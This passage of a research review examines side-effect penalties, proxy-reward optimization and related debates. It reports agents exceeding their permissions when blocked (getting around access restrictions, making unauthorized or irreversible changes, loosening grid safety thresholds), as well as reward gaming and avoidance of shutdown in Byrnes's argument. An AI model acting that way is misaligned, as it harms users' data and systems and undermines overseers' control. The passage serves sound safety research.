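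Finding the exact best sequence of questions took about 41 seconds of computation per question with 14 carpets. With two faster rules, the robot asked nearly as few questions. Both studies measure the burden on people by the number of features in the questions, not by how long they take to answer. They also assume that an answer about one carpet gives no information about another, although the 2018 paper suggests grouping objects that people are sure to treat alike. The robot can ask only about features it represents, so if a vase is missing from its list, the robot will neither lock it nor ask about it.

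### Choosing how to ask

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. It can ask a person to approve an action, rank two actions, demonstrate a safe action, or correct the robot as it moves. In some versions the person also says how severe the damage would be. The method assigns each format its own level of effort and a probability that the person will respond.

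The robot groups similar states and asks more often in groups where earlier answers showed its predictions were wrong. It chooses a question format based on what it has learned from each format, how much effort answering takes, and how likely the person is to respond. It then trains a classifier on the answers to predict how bad each action's side effects would be, so a few answers about vases on hard floors can help it avoid breaking other vases on hard floors.

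Across four simulated environments, this method reduced side effects at least as well as the alternatives for the same budget. Corrections were often the most effective single format, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Avoiding damage also made trips longer. In a city where the robot could damage grass, the average trip cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties in advance. In the vase environment, the corresponding figures were 63.0, 36.0 and 54.5.

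People can also change the robot's surroundings, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) calls environment shaping. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Someone could roll up the rug before the robot starts, but they would first have to know that the rug was at risk.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot initially assumes that every action is safe, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' rule. It therefore doesn't try to avoid damage until someone tells it about that damage or a similar case. The experiments used simulated people who didn't always give feedback, but whose feedback was immediate and assumed to be accurate. A real person who approved a route without noticing the vase would teach the robot that breaking the vase is acceptable.

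## Does indifference turn into damage?

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot assumes that untested actions are safe. How risky this is depends on how often agents damage things that their reward ignores. On the first view, such damage should be rare because most features have nothing to do with the task. Supporters of the other views expect it often enough to want some protection, and their best-known argument is a mathematical model of scarce resources.

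### A model with scarce resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, such as the number of unbroken vases. People's utility U rises with every attribute. The agent instead maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and leaves the rest unmentioned.

A constraint function C also increases with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i. The agent moves through feasible states to maximize the proxy utility.

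Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

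Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. This already uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The best point is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a total of 20. The table shows an agent raising revenue and engagement equally while diversity and well-being fall equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Rewarded total | True total |
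|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The agent does a lot of good at first, and people are no worse off than at the start until the rewarded total passes 14. The final step raises the rewarded total by only 0.14 but wipes out the last 2 units of diversity and well-being. Amodei and colleagues warned about this kind of bad trade-off.

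### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the agent's optimization converges to a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the agent has settled on a state in which well-being is still above its minimum. Slightly lowering well-being frees some of the budget, which the agent can spend on revenue. The new state is affordable and has a higher proxy utility, so the agent had not finished optimizing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal version of the result, that such a system will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

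Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result isn't necessarily bad for people. If the recommendation system had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), the total would have risen from 4 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being disappeared. Neth gives a case where maximizing the proxy is exactly right. There are two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 5. People's utility is x + 2y, and the agent maximizes only y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people, so they gain from every trade.

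### When utility falls as low as you like

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the trades eventually become bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. A state far enough away in any direction therefore either exceeds the cost limit or has utility below u.

If the condition holds, then for every u, however low, maximizing any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the agent can maximize some proxy without utility staying below a certain level.

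For the main direction of the proof, compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility. From there, the agent can again lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy utility than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. An agent that keeps maximizing the proxy has to go past this point. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take an unbounded set, as in the x + 2y example, and construct a proxy that leads the agent along it.

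Another of Neth's examples shows how bad this can get. People care equally about happiness x and beauty y, which are constrained by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, but the agent maximizes only happiness. The starting point is (3, 3), for a total of 6. Neth assumes beauty can't fall below zero, and the other rows of the table show what happens if it can.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final total |
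|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the agent gives up 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness. The recommendation example can't get this bad. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing it.

Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, the theorem guarantees damage only if the minimum is low enough, which compactness alone does not ensure. With a minimum of zero and a start at (2, 2), the total in the example rises from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness is not necessary for damage. Requiring it for every u excludes any utility function that has a worst possible value, yet maximizing a proxy can make people worse off under such functions too.

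These objections seem right, but they don't undermine the swap argument. In the recommendation example, people end up worse off than they started even though nothing can go below zero. Theorem 2 adds little for household objects, since a robot can't break more vases than there are, but losing all of them would still leave people worse off.

### Small weights instead of zero

Giving every attribute some weight helps a lot in the recommendation example, even if the weights are wrong. If the designers give diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two, the agent ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), for a total of 19.0. With a seventh of the weight, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), and the total is back to its starting value of 16. Only smaller weights leave people worse off than they were at the start.

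Larger mistakes can still do serious damage. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off differently than people do. They prove that if there is a low-utility state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads the agent to it. In the recommendation example, one such state is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

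### When the argument does not apply

An agent gains from lowering an attribute that its reward omits only if doing so frees something it can use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this into their model by assuming that raising any attribute uses more of a limited resource. If content diversity took up no attention or screen space, the agent would have no reason to reduce it, because revenue wouldn't rise. Likewise, a robot gains useful floor space by displacing a vase on its shortest path, but not by displacing one in the corner.

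The strongest argument for the first view is that many features probably don't compete with the task. But which features compete also depends on what the agent can do. A robot that can only drive has no use for the vase in the corner, but one that can also buy and sell things might sell it to pay for supplies.

The agent may also stop before the trades turn bad. In the recommendation example, it can reach 99% of the highest possible rewarded total without leaving people worse off than at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses a mixture of policies P that maximizes

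λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P, P₀)

P₀ is a mixture of the best policies someone could pick without knowing anything about the particular environment or people's preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀, and λ sets the optimization pressure. Unless the policies in P₀ are all equally good, there is some proxy and some λ with which the agent does better than P₀ on average, however little information the designer can give about people's preferences. With unlimited pressure, the same agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information. The second result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about other outcomes, or at least about those outside its cluster. This assumption seems too pessimistic for things like vases.

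Stopping early is hard to rely on, though. Designers who measure only revenue and engagement can't tell when the true total peaks. The agent may also take a worse route than the one in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent is free to destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. For their more hopeful results about updating the reward, they assume an efficient agent, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as its gains require.

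### Updating the reward along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies start from the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility people gain per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommendation example, it equals 1/(2s_i). At the start, it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so a little more budget adds seven times as much utility when spent on revenue or engagement as on diversity or well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, and no small shift of budget between attributes increases utility.

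One remedy is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant, as an ideal impact penalty would, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But if diversity and well-being stay at 7, the budget is already spent and revenue and engagement can't rise above 1 each, so the system does no good even though it avoids damage.

Another is to reward the most sensitive attributes and to update the reward as sensitivities change. With an efficient agent, every increase in the proxy then makes people better off, as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react. But the guarantee can end early. Suppose the system starts at (1, 3, 3, 9), also worth 16, and the designers can reward at most two attributes at once. They reward revenue until it reaches 3, and the agent takes the resources from well-being. Three attributes are then equally sensitive, so the guarantee ends at a total of about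 17.5.

Combining the two remedies works best. In each round, the designers reward the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds the others constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent can first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then trade well-being for engagement until both are 5. The total reaches 20 in two rounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some smoothness conditions, this method always converges to the best achievable utility.

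Every version that updates the reward requires people to know how much each attribute matters at the moment and to be able to change the agent's reward. These versions work well for a preference people left out because they could list only a few at a time, but not for a vase nobody thinks of, because nobody will ever add it to the reward.

### Trade-offs and accidents

The model covers damage by trade-off, in which the agent earns more reward by causing the damage, as when a robot breaks a vase to save two steps. An agent can also cause damage by accident and gain nothing from it. For example, it might wander into a vase, or have two equally short routes and pick the one with a vase in the way.

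A small penalty is often enough to prevent an accident, because the agent gives up little or nothing by avoiding it. To prevent a trade-off, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by doing the damage. In the first section's example, a vase weight of −0.05 was too small to send the robot around the vase, but it would have been enough if both routes had been equally short.

A more skilled agent should have fewer accidents because it makes fewer pointless moves, but it also finds more ways to gain reward by causing damage. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid and gets reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. An incompetent agent couldn't make that change because its code wouldn't be accepted.

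*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, similarly distinguishes "effect indifference", which is damage that the reward ignores, from "reward trade-off", which is damage that arises when an agent uses resources it shares with others. One side effect can be both. For example, in SafeLife, the grid world from the second view, the reward ignores the green cells, but they can also block the agent's way, so destroying them is sometimes useful.

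### More training in SafeLife

Burden and colleagues trained two standard kinds of learning agent, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. The agents had to build patterns in marked areas and then reach an exit. They tested each agent on 13,000 levels of varying difficulty, along with an agent that moved at random. A side-effect score of 0 means the green cells were undisturbed, and a score of 1 means they were all destroyed.

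| Agent | Levels passed | Share of possible reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

More training raised the reward but did not clearly change the side effects. The random agent did by far the most damage, so accidents must account for much of the damage in this environment. The least damaging agent passed fewer levels than the random one. It also explored only about 7% of the board, so it may have been safe mainly because it hardly went anywhere.

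The PPO agents caused the fewest side effects on levels where they earned almost no reward or nearly all of it, and the most on levels in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agents only partly know what to do on the levels in between. That would fit the idea that accidents become rarer with skill, but the agents also tended to earn the maximum reward in short episodes on easy levels, where they had less time to disturb anything. The side-effect score also doesn't show whether destroying a green cell helped the agent, so these results can't separate accidents from trade-offs.

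### More capable language models

Later studies of language-model agents have found mixed results. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to find irreversible changes outside the task's scope. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, caused such damage on seven tasks. The four most capable models each caused it on one, and the rest on two or three. The models also differ in their training data and developers, so capability may not be the reason for the difference.

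Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task, and the other three leading models failed on the same one. The task involves a change that needs approval from a review board, and the agent is supposed to stop and wait. In 18 of 20 damaging runs by three of the other models, the agent left the status of the change alone and edited something else, such as a description or closing notes. This looks more like carelessness than a trade-off in which the agent skips approval to get the job done.

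Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, found signs of the opposite trend. They gave agents simple tasks and added a harmless obstacle, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. The agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity in 64.9% of 2,000 such runs, but in only one of 406 successful runs without an obstacle. Five of the 13 types of unsafe behavior, including searching far beyond the task and getting around access restrictions, became steadily more common in newer and larger GPT models. These agents broke rules while trying to finish a blocked task, as one would expect from trade-offs.

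Jha and colleagues consider their evidence for a trend with capability to be limited, and many of these behaviors broke rules without damaging anything. Task completion is also a poor measure of safety. In the office tests from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

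### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the two explanations with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the unmentioned object is in the agent's way or off to the side. They would train the same agent for longer and longer on the same reward, then measure both the damage and how much reward the damage brought. If damage fell towards zero with training when the object was off to the side but stayed high when it was in the way, that would support the scarce-resources account. If it fell in both cases, the first view would look much safer to accept. Researchers could adapt SafeLife's level generator for this by placing the green cells either across the agent's route or away from it.

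For language models, a fair test would use several sizes of one model family with the same training recipe, and pairs of tasks in which an unauthorized change helps finish one task but not the other. Researchers would also need a sample of ordinary requests to estimate how often something people value conflicts with the task. The SafeLife levels, Khurdi's 20 tasks and the obstacles that Jha and colleagues added can't provide that estimate, because their designers deliberately made damage or unsafe behavior possible.

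## Can caution be defined without knowing what people value?

When an unmentioned object is in the agent's way, the agent needs a reason to leave it alone. In their general form, relative reachability and AUP provide one without using any information about what people value. Turner argued in 2018 for keeping this information out of the penalty. Engineers want a penalty because their reward may be wrong, and if they also base the penalty on learned values, the same mistake can make both wrong.

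Rohin Shah, first author of the RLSP paper, doubts that such a penalty can work. On AXRP, Krakovna credited him with the objection and said she pretty much agreed.

### Objective, safe and useful

Shah argues that an impact penalty can hardly be objective, safe and useful at the same time. "Objective" means independent of human values, "safe" means the penalty prevents every catastrophic plan, and "useful" means the agent can still do things people want.

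It is easy to design a penalty that is objective and safe but useless. Suppose the task reward can't exceed 1, doing nothing earns 0, and the penalty is 2 for anything except doing nothing. The agent then never acts. Shah pointed out that this penalty meets nearly all the requirements on Turner's list for impact measures. A penalty of zero is objective and useful but not safe.

Shah illustrated the role of values with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go. If people had cared enormously about staying the best at Go, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been just as small. A penalty that ignores values has to treat that case and the real one the same way, either allowing AlphaGo in both or forbidding it in both.

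Turner replied that people's goals are not like this. Someone who loses to a Go program can still switch it off and pursue nearly everything else they want, but a catastrophe destroys the ability to pursue many goals at once. Wei Dai, another critic, suggested a goal that a single violation could ruin forever: never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people's goals have this all-or-nothing form. Shah agreed that his own Go example was a bit extreme. He also said he hadn't proved his general claim, but that anyone proposing a penalty should explain how it avoids the conflict.

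Turner is probably right about most human goals, but his reply relies on a fact about what people value, namely that they can tolerate most losses they can recover from.

### The bucket by the pool

Stuart Armstrong gives a more ordinary example. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and if it takes the fastest route, it will knock a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the water in the pool.

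| Water in the bucket | What people want back | Can the robot restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | Roughly the same amount | Yes, by dipping the bucket in the pool |
| Water with salts balanced for an industrial process | The same mix of salts | Only with a lot of work |
| Water from the last bath of the owner's late husband | That very water | No |

Armstrong argues that always avoiding the bucket is not a solution, because almost any action does irreparable harm by the standards of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

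Suppose that knocking over the bucket saves g units of reward and has an impact of p, and that β is the weight on the impact penalty. The robot then knocks the bucket over when βp is less than g. People want it to do this if the bucket holds ordinary water but not if it holds the husband's bathwater, so βp must be below g in the first case and above g in the second. If the two buckets look alike and the penalty uses no information about people, p is the same for both, so no value of β gives the right behavior in both cases.

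The industrial water is a weaker example. If spilling it stops a factory, many states become harder to reach, so a general penalty can detect the difference. AUP also captures roughly how hard it would be to make the mixture again, through the auxiliary goals that need it. But hardly any randomly chosen goal depends on whose bath the water came from.

Krakovna answers that an engineer can lower β when the task is urgent, for example when the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool. To protect a particular bucket, the engineer can use the state weights Krakovna proposed for relative reachability. She accepts that these weights contain information about human preferences.

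### Yellow lights and air currents

In *Simplified preferences needed*, Armstrong extends the objection to every attempt to define low impact in the abstract. He imagines a goal that assigns an astronomically bad value to a yellow light coming on in a certain room. By that standard, starting a nuclear war has less impact than turning on the light. Nobody has this goal, but an engineer who wants low impact for all possible goals has to account for it.

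He also asks why a penalty on irreversible change should protect the vases in a room but not its convection currents, since the currents never return to exactly their earlier state either. The relative reachability calculation shows how much trouble this can cause. In the earlier example with γ_r = 1, breaking the first vase gave a d of 0.5, and a β above 4 was enough to stop the agent from breaking it for a shortcut worth 2 units.

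Now suppose the description of the room also includes ten yes-or-no properties of the air, and that crossing the room by either route permanently fixes all ten. Each fixed property halves the number of reachable states. Going around the vase gives a d of 1 − 2^(−10), and going through it gives 1 − 2^(−11), so breaking the vase adds less than 0.0005 to d.

Protecting the vase now requires a β above 4,096. At that strength, the robot loses more than 4,000 units by crossing the room, so it stays put unless the task is worth at least that much. If β is low enough for it to cross for an ordinary reward, it breaks the vase. As Shah predicted, the engineer cannot have both safety and usefulness.

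Removing the ten air properties solves the problem, but the engineer removes them because people don't care about them, which is itself a judgment about what people value.

### The butterfly and the hurricane

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about a butterfly that flaps its wings and so changes all the weather on Earth a year later. That probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city should. He asked how a measure could distinguish the two without relying on what people care about.

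Krakovna sees problems both with penalizing butterfly effects and with not penalizing them. An agent that isn't penalized for them has an incentive to use them to get what it wants. It might give a man apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits he wants, because this will eventually change how he votes. Penalizing butterfly effects also creates odd incentives, and may again produce an agent that does nothing in a chaotic environment.

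She suggested that rewarding agents for behavior people can understand might help, because nobody could make sense of the apricots. She didn't know whether this would work.

Lindner and colleagues take up a proposal from Armstrong and Levinstein that seems more promising. The penalty would compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all the disturbances the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing two particular futures. Suppose the chance of a hurricane is 5% whether the robot walks across the room or stands still. The actual weather will differ, but the probability stays the same, so the robot isn't penalized for walking. If the robot finds a way to raise the chance to 90%, the penalty would reflect the increase of 85 percentage points.

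This separates the butterfly from the hurricane mostly by what the agent can predict and control. It needs much less information about values than Filan's question suggests, although someone still has to choose which outcomes to track. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021. They also rejected limiting the agent's ability to predict, since it needs good predictions to avoid doing harm.

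A robot that raises the chance of a hurricane from 5% to 90% changes the probability by 85 points, and so does a robot that lowers it from 90% to 5%. Only people's preferences make the first change terrible and the second wonderful.

### When less impact is worse

Lindner and colleagues describe the true reward as having two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment. An impact penalty is a rough stand-in for the second part.

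Their main example of how this fails is an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system gets reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste, compared with a plant that isn't running. Suppose two reactions each earn 100 units. One releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste, and the other releases 30 kilograms of harmless oxygen. With a penalty of β per kilogram, their scores are

100 − 10β for the toxic reaction, and 100 − 30β for the harmless one.

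The toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless one at every β above zero, and when β exceeds 10, the system shuts down the plant. It therefore never chooses the harmless reaction. The engineer has to specify that toxic waste matters and oxygen doesn't.

A penalty on all change can also discourage improvements. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, people would want it to do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to. Lindner and colleagues admit that very good unexpected effects may be rare.

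### Where the human information goes

Lindner and colleagues also show that relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one formula:

d = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current state))

Each V_x measures how good a state is for some purpose x, such as reaching a particular state or pursuing an auxiliary goal. The weight w_x sets how much that purpose counts. The function f determines how gains and losses count. AUP uses the absolute difference, while relative reachability counts only losses. An engineer can therefore add information about what people value by choosing the purposes, the weights or f, without replacing the method.

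Krakovna has suggested several ways to do this. People's feedback could determine the weights, as in her proposal to learn which future tasks are likely. The auxiliary goals could be a broad sample of things people care about, in the hope that protecting those also protects the rest. A household robot could also learn to handle objects while doing its chores, and engineers could define the auxiliary goals using the features it learns. She hoped that good features might make separate weights unnecessary, but she hadn't tried to build this.

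She also treats the preferences that RLSP infers from the initial state as effectively an impact measure that requires no extra human input. RLSP handles the toy train's batteries correctly, where relative reachability fails. Treating inferred preferences this way brings the second view close to the third. Krakovna wrote that impact measures can use human preferences as long as they need less input than learning values in general, and Armstrong replied that he fully agreed.

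Overman and Bayati's 2026 work shows the same trend. Their adjustable version of AUP has a formal guarantee on how often the agent commits violations. The guarantee is valuable, but someone has to decide what counts as a violation.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without measuring impact. Limiting how hard an agent optimizes makes it less dangerous but also less valuable. They suggest that an agent might avoid this trade-off by continuing to learn people's preferences while it works.

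### Is it easier than learning values?

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much information about human values a useful penalty needs. Armstrong argues that it needs strictly less than a full account of them. People with very different moral and political views can agree on the advice "Don't needlessly smash the vases, but the convection currents are not important". An engineer can therefore write a penalty that suits all of them without settling their disagreements.

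Amodei and colleagues give another reason for optimism. Side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. If so, engineers could learn a penalty from people's preferences once, like the shared rewards and constraints of the fourth view, and reuse it for many tasks without collecting preferences again for each one.

Even if defining caution is strictly easier than learning values, it may still be very hard. Armstrong expects that choosing what the penalty should protect will be much harder than the rest of the problem, an intuition based on his own failed attempts. Filan has questioned whether the penalty would still be needed once engineers have a description of the world that captures what people care about, since they could perhaps just use it to learn values.

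Krakovna replied that a separate penalty is easier to inspect. An engineer can check whether the part of the reward meant to keep impact low covers vases, which is harder when everything is in one learned function. She was not very certain that this advantage would be enough. She also warned that a penalty that seems to work could give people a false sense of security and lead them to leave out other safeguards.

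In a discussion of Armstrong's essay, Shah said he wouldn't apply his objection to corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI system. He argued that programmers often get decent results on problems that no method can solve in every case, and that a capable system might never treat a hatred of yellow lights as a reasonable goal. Armstrong answered that someone still has to define "reasonable". They seem to disagree partly about how much confidence is enough. Shah thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but couldn't guarantee that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

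### Turner's smaller aim

Turner argues that building an AI that does only small things shouldn't require a full specification of value. He thinks it seems to require one only because people describe "small" by listing all the bad things they want to rule out.

Turner later distinguished two purposes for an impact measure. The first is to stop an agent from gaining so much power that people can no longer correct it, and he thinks this needs no account of what people value. The agent could pursue its goal while being penalized for becoming more able to pursue it. The second is to prevent ordinary damage, which he agrees requires some information about people's preferences. No general penalty can determine how people compare harm to cats with harm to pigeons. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also can't protect a vase on the other side of the planet, because breaking it hardly affects what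 the agent can do.

Turner has suggested, with low confidence, his own conflict between having large effects, making few assumptions about values, and not needing a ready-made description of the world. His method gives up large effects. That is fine for a warehouse robot, but less so for a system that people want to use to reform institutions or negotiate treaties, where the goal is a large change.

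In 2020, Turner withdrew his support for the list of requirements that Shah had criticized. When he finished a series of essays on impact, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks, with agents less capable than people. He has since become less hopeful about building safe advanced systems through explicit low-impact objectives, though he still thinks the research helps explain why agents seek power. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still describe making low impact useful for safety as a goal for future research.

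### Other uses for the same measure

Some of the dispute comes from people expecting different things of impact measures. Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* separates several possible uses, partly to explain why some researchers are so much more pessimistic than others. He notes that one possible reply to critics is that nobody meant these penalties to be a complete solution.

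Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, doubts that adding an impact penalty to the training objective will help much. He would rather use a similar calculation to test whether a system is neutral between goals, helping with all of them about equally. He would give the system each goal in turn, measure the gain over doing nothing, and take the standard deviation of the gains instead of AUP's sum of absolute changes.

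Suppose one system raises the attainable value of three goals by 5 each, and another raises it by 0, 0 and 15. The average gain is 5 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first system and about 7.1 for the second. A high standard deviation could be a sign of a system that is good at raising ad revenue but bad at improving well-being.

The test still depends on which goals the engineer includes. No system can help anyone build a perpetual motion machine, so adding that goal would make an even-handed system look biased. Hubinger wrote that future work would need to find a set of goals that covers everything people care about.

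Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask for feedback. The robot at the pool would notice that knocking over the bucket has a large impact and ask the owner about the water, without needing to know about the late husband in advance. This looks like the most practical way to combine the second and fourth views, provided the description of the world is coarse enough that the robot doesn't also ask about the air.

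### Measuring how much people have to say

Researchers could test how much preference information a side-effect penalty needs. They would collect a small, fixed number of answers, perhaps 100, about which changes bother people in a few kinds of environment. They would use these answers to set the penalty, then apply it unaltered in a new kind of environment. For comparison, they would test a penalty set without any answers and a reward learned from the same answers without a penalty.

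The new environment should include pairs like the two buckets, which look the same but matter differently to people, along with a clue that an attentive agent could find or ask about. It should also include changes that people want, so that an agent can't score well by doing nothing. In 2021, Krakovna said that researchers still lacked even basic tests in realistic settings, such as whether a penalty makes a robot walk around the vases in a simulated room.

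*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a related measure, which is how well agents do by the true reward as a learner uses more preferences to correct a given reward function. The kind of comparison mattered as well as the number. When half of the new comparisons were between runs of the same policy, the method generally needed more data and became less stable, although in a simulated pandemic it eventually did better. A test of impact penalties should therefore report both what people compared and how many answers they gave.

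It would support Krakovna if the penalty with 100 answers prevented more damage than the reward learned from the same answers, while still completing the task. If the penalty needed about as many answers as learning the reward directly, Filan's doubt would look justified. If the penalty with no answers did just as well, even on the buckets, that would seriously weaken Shah's objection.

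## Do language-model agents learn caution from broad training?

A language model may already contain most of the 100 answers an engineer needs about which changes bother people. Its training text includes many examples of people complaining about deleted files, apologizing for breaking things and asking before they borrow something. The robots in the earlier examples had nothing like this to learn from. If broad training makes a model cautious by default, the features that a narrow reward omits may be much safer than those examples suggest.

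### How text could supply a default

An agent can know what people value and still not be careful, but in language models knowledge shapes behavior more directly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and later it produces the text it predicts. If the people in its training data usually ask before deleting something, the model will tend to ask too. Steven Byrnes, who is very pessimistic about AI in general, accepts this point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks people can mostly take the friendliness of today's language models at face value because the models inherit it from human behavior.

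A short calculation shows how this caution could survive training on a reward that ignores side effects. When engineers train a model on human feedback, they often penalize it for drifting too far from the pretrained version. The model then maximizes

average reward − β · D(π, π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the pretrained one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Marklund and colleagues used. For a choice between two actions, the best policy satisfies

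new odds = old odds × exp(extra reward / β)

Suppose the disk is full, and the pretrained model deletes the user's old drafts in 1% of runs and asks first in the other 99%. The reward has no term for the drafts, but the model may finish the task sooner by deleting them.

| Extra reward for deleting the drafts | β | Runs in which the model deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value above 0 | 1% |
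| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.6% |

In the first row, the reward does not depend on the drafts, and the model stays as careful as it was before. An agent that learned from scratch would have no such habit. In the other rows, the damage brings extra reward, and the inherited caution disappears quickly as β falls. Broad training should therefore protect people better against accidents than against trade-offs. The protection also depends on the 1% figure, and the training text includes many careless people.

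### Byrnes's case for indifference

Byrnes's 2025 essay responds to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards built from measurable signals. If a user asks for help getting fit, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction could adjust the formula over time.

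Byrnes points out that such an agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. The reward omits the user's freedom, just as the robot's reward omits the vase. Engineers can switch the agent off and correct the reward when they notice a problem, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can plan ways to avoid being switched off.

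He also explains why watching people wouldn't make such an agent considerate. Suppose it sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing gets him some, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it wants ice cream too. Most people also feel some desire to follow the norm, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. He argues that nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function, so the agent will be indifferent to people by default.

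Byrnes's follow-up, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He sees only two practical ways for an AI system to do impressive things, which are imitating skilled people and searching for actions that bring about some outcome. He thinks language models aren't ruthless because they get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. He predicts that either they will stay limited by human data and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will make them rely on search, which will make them ruthless.

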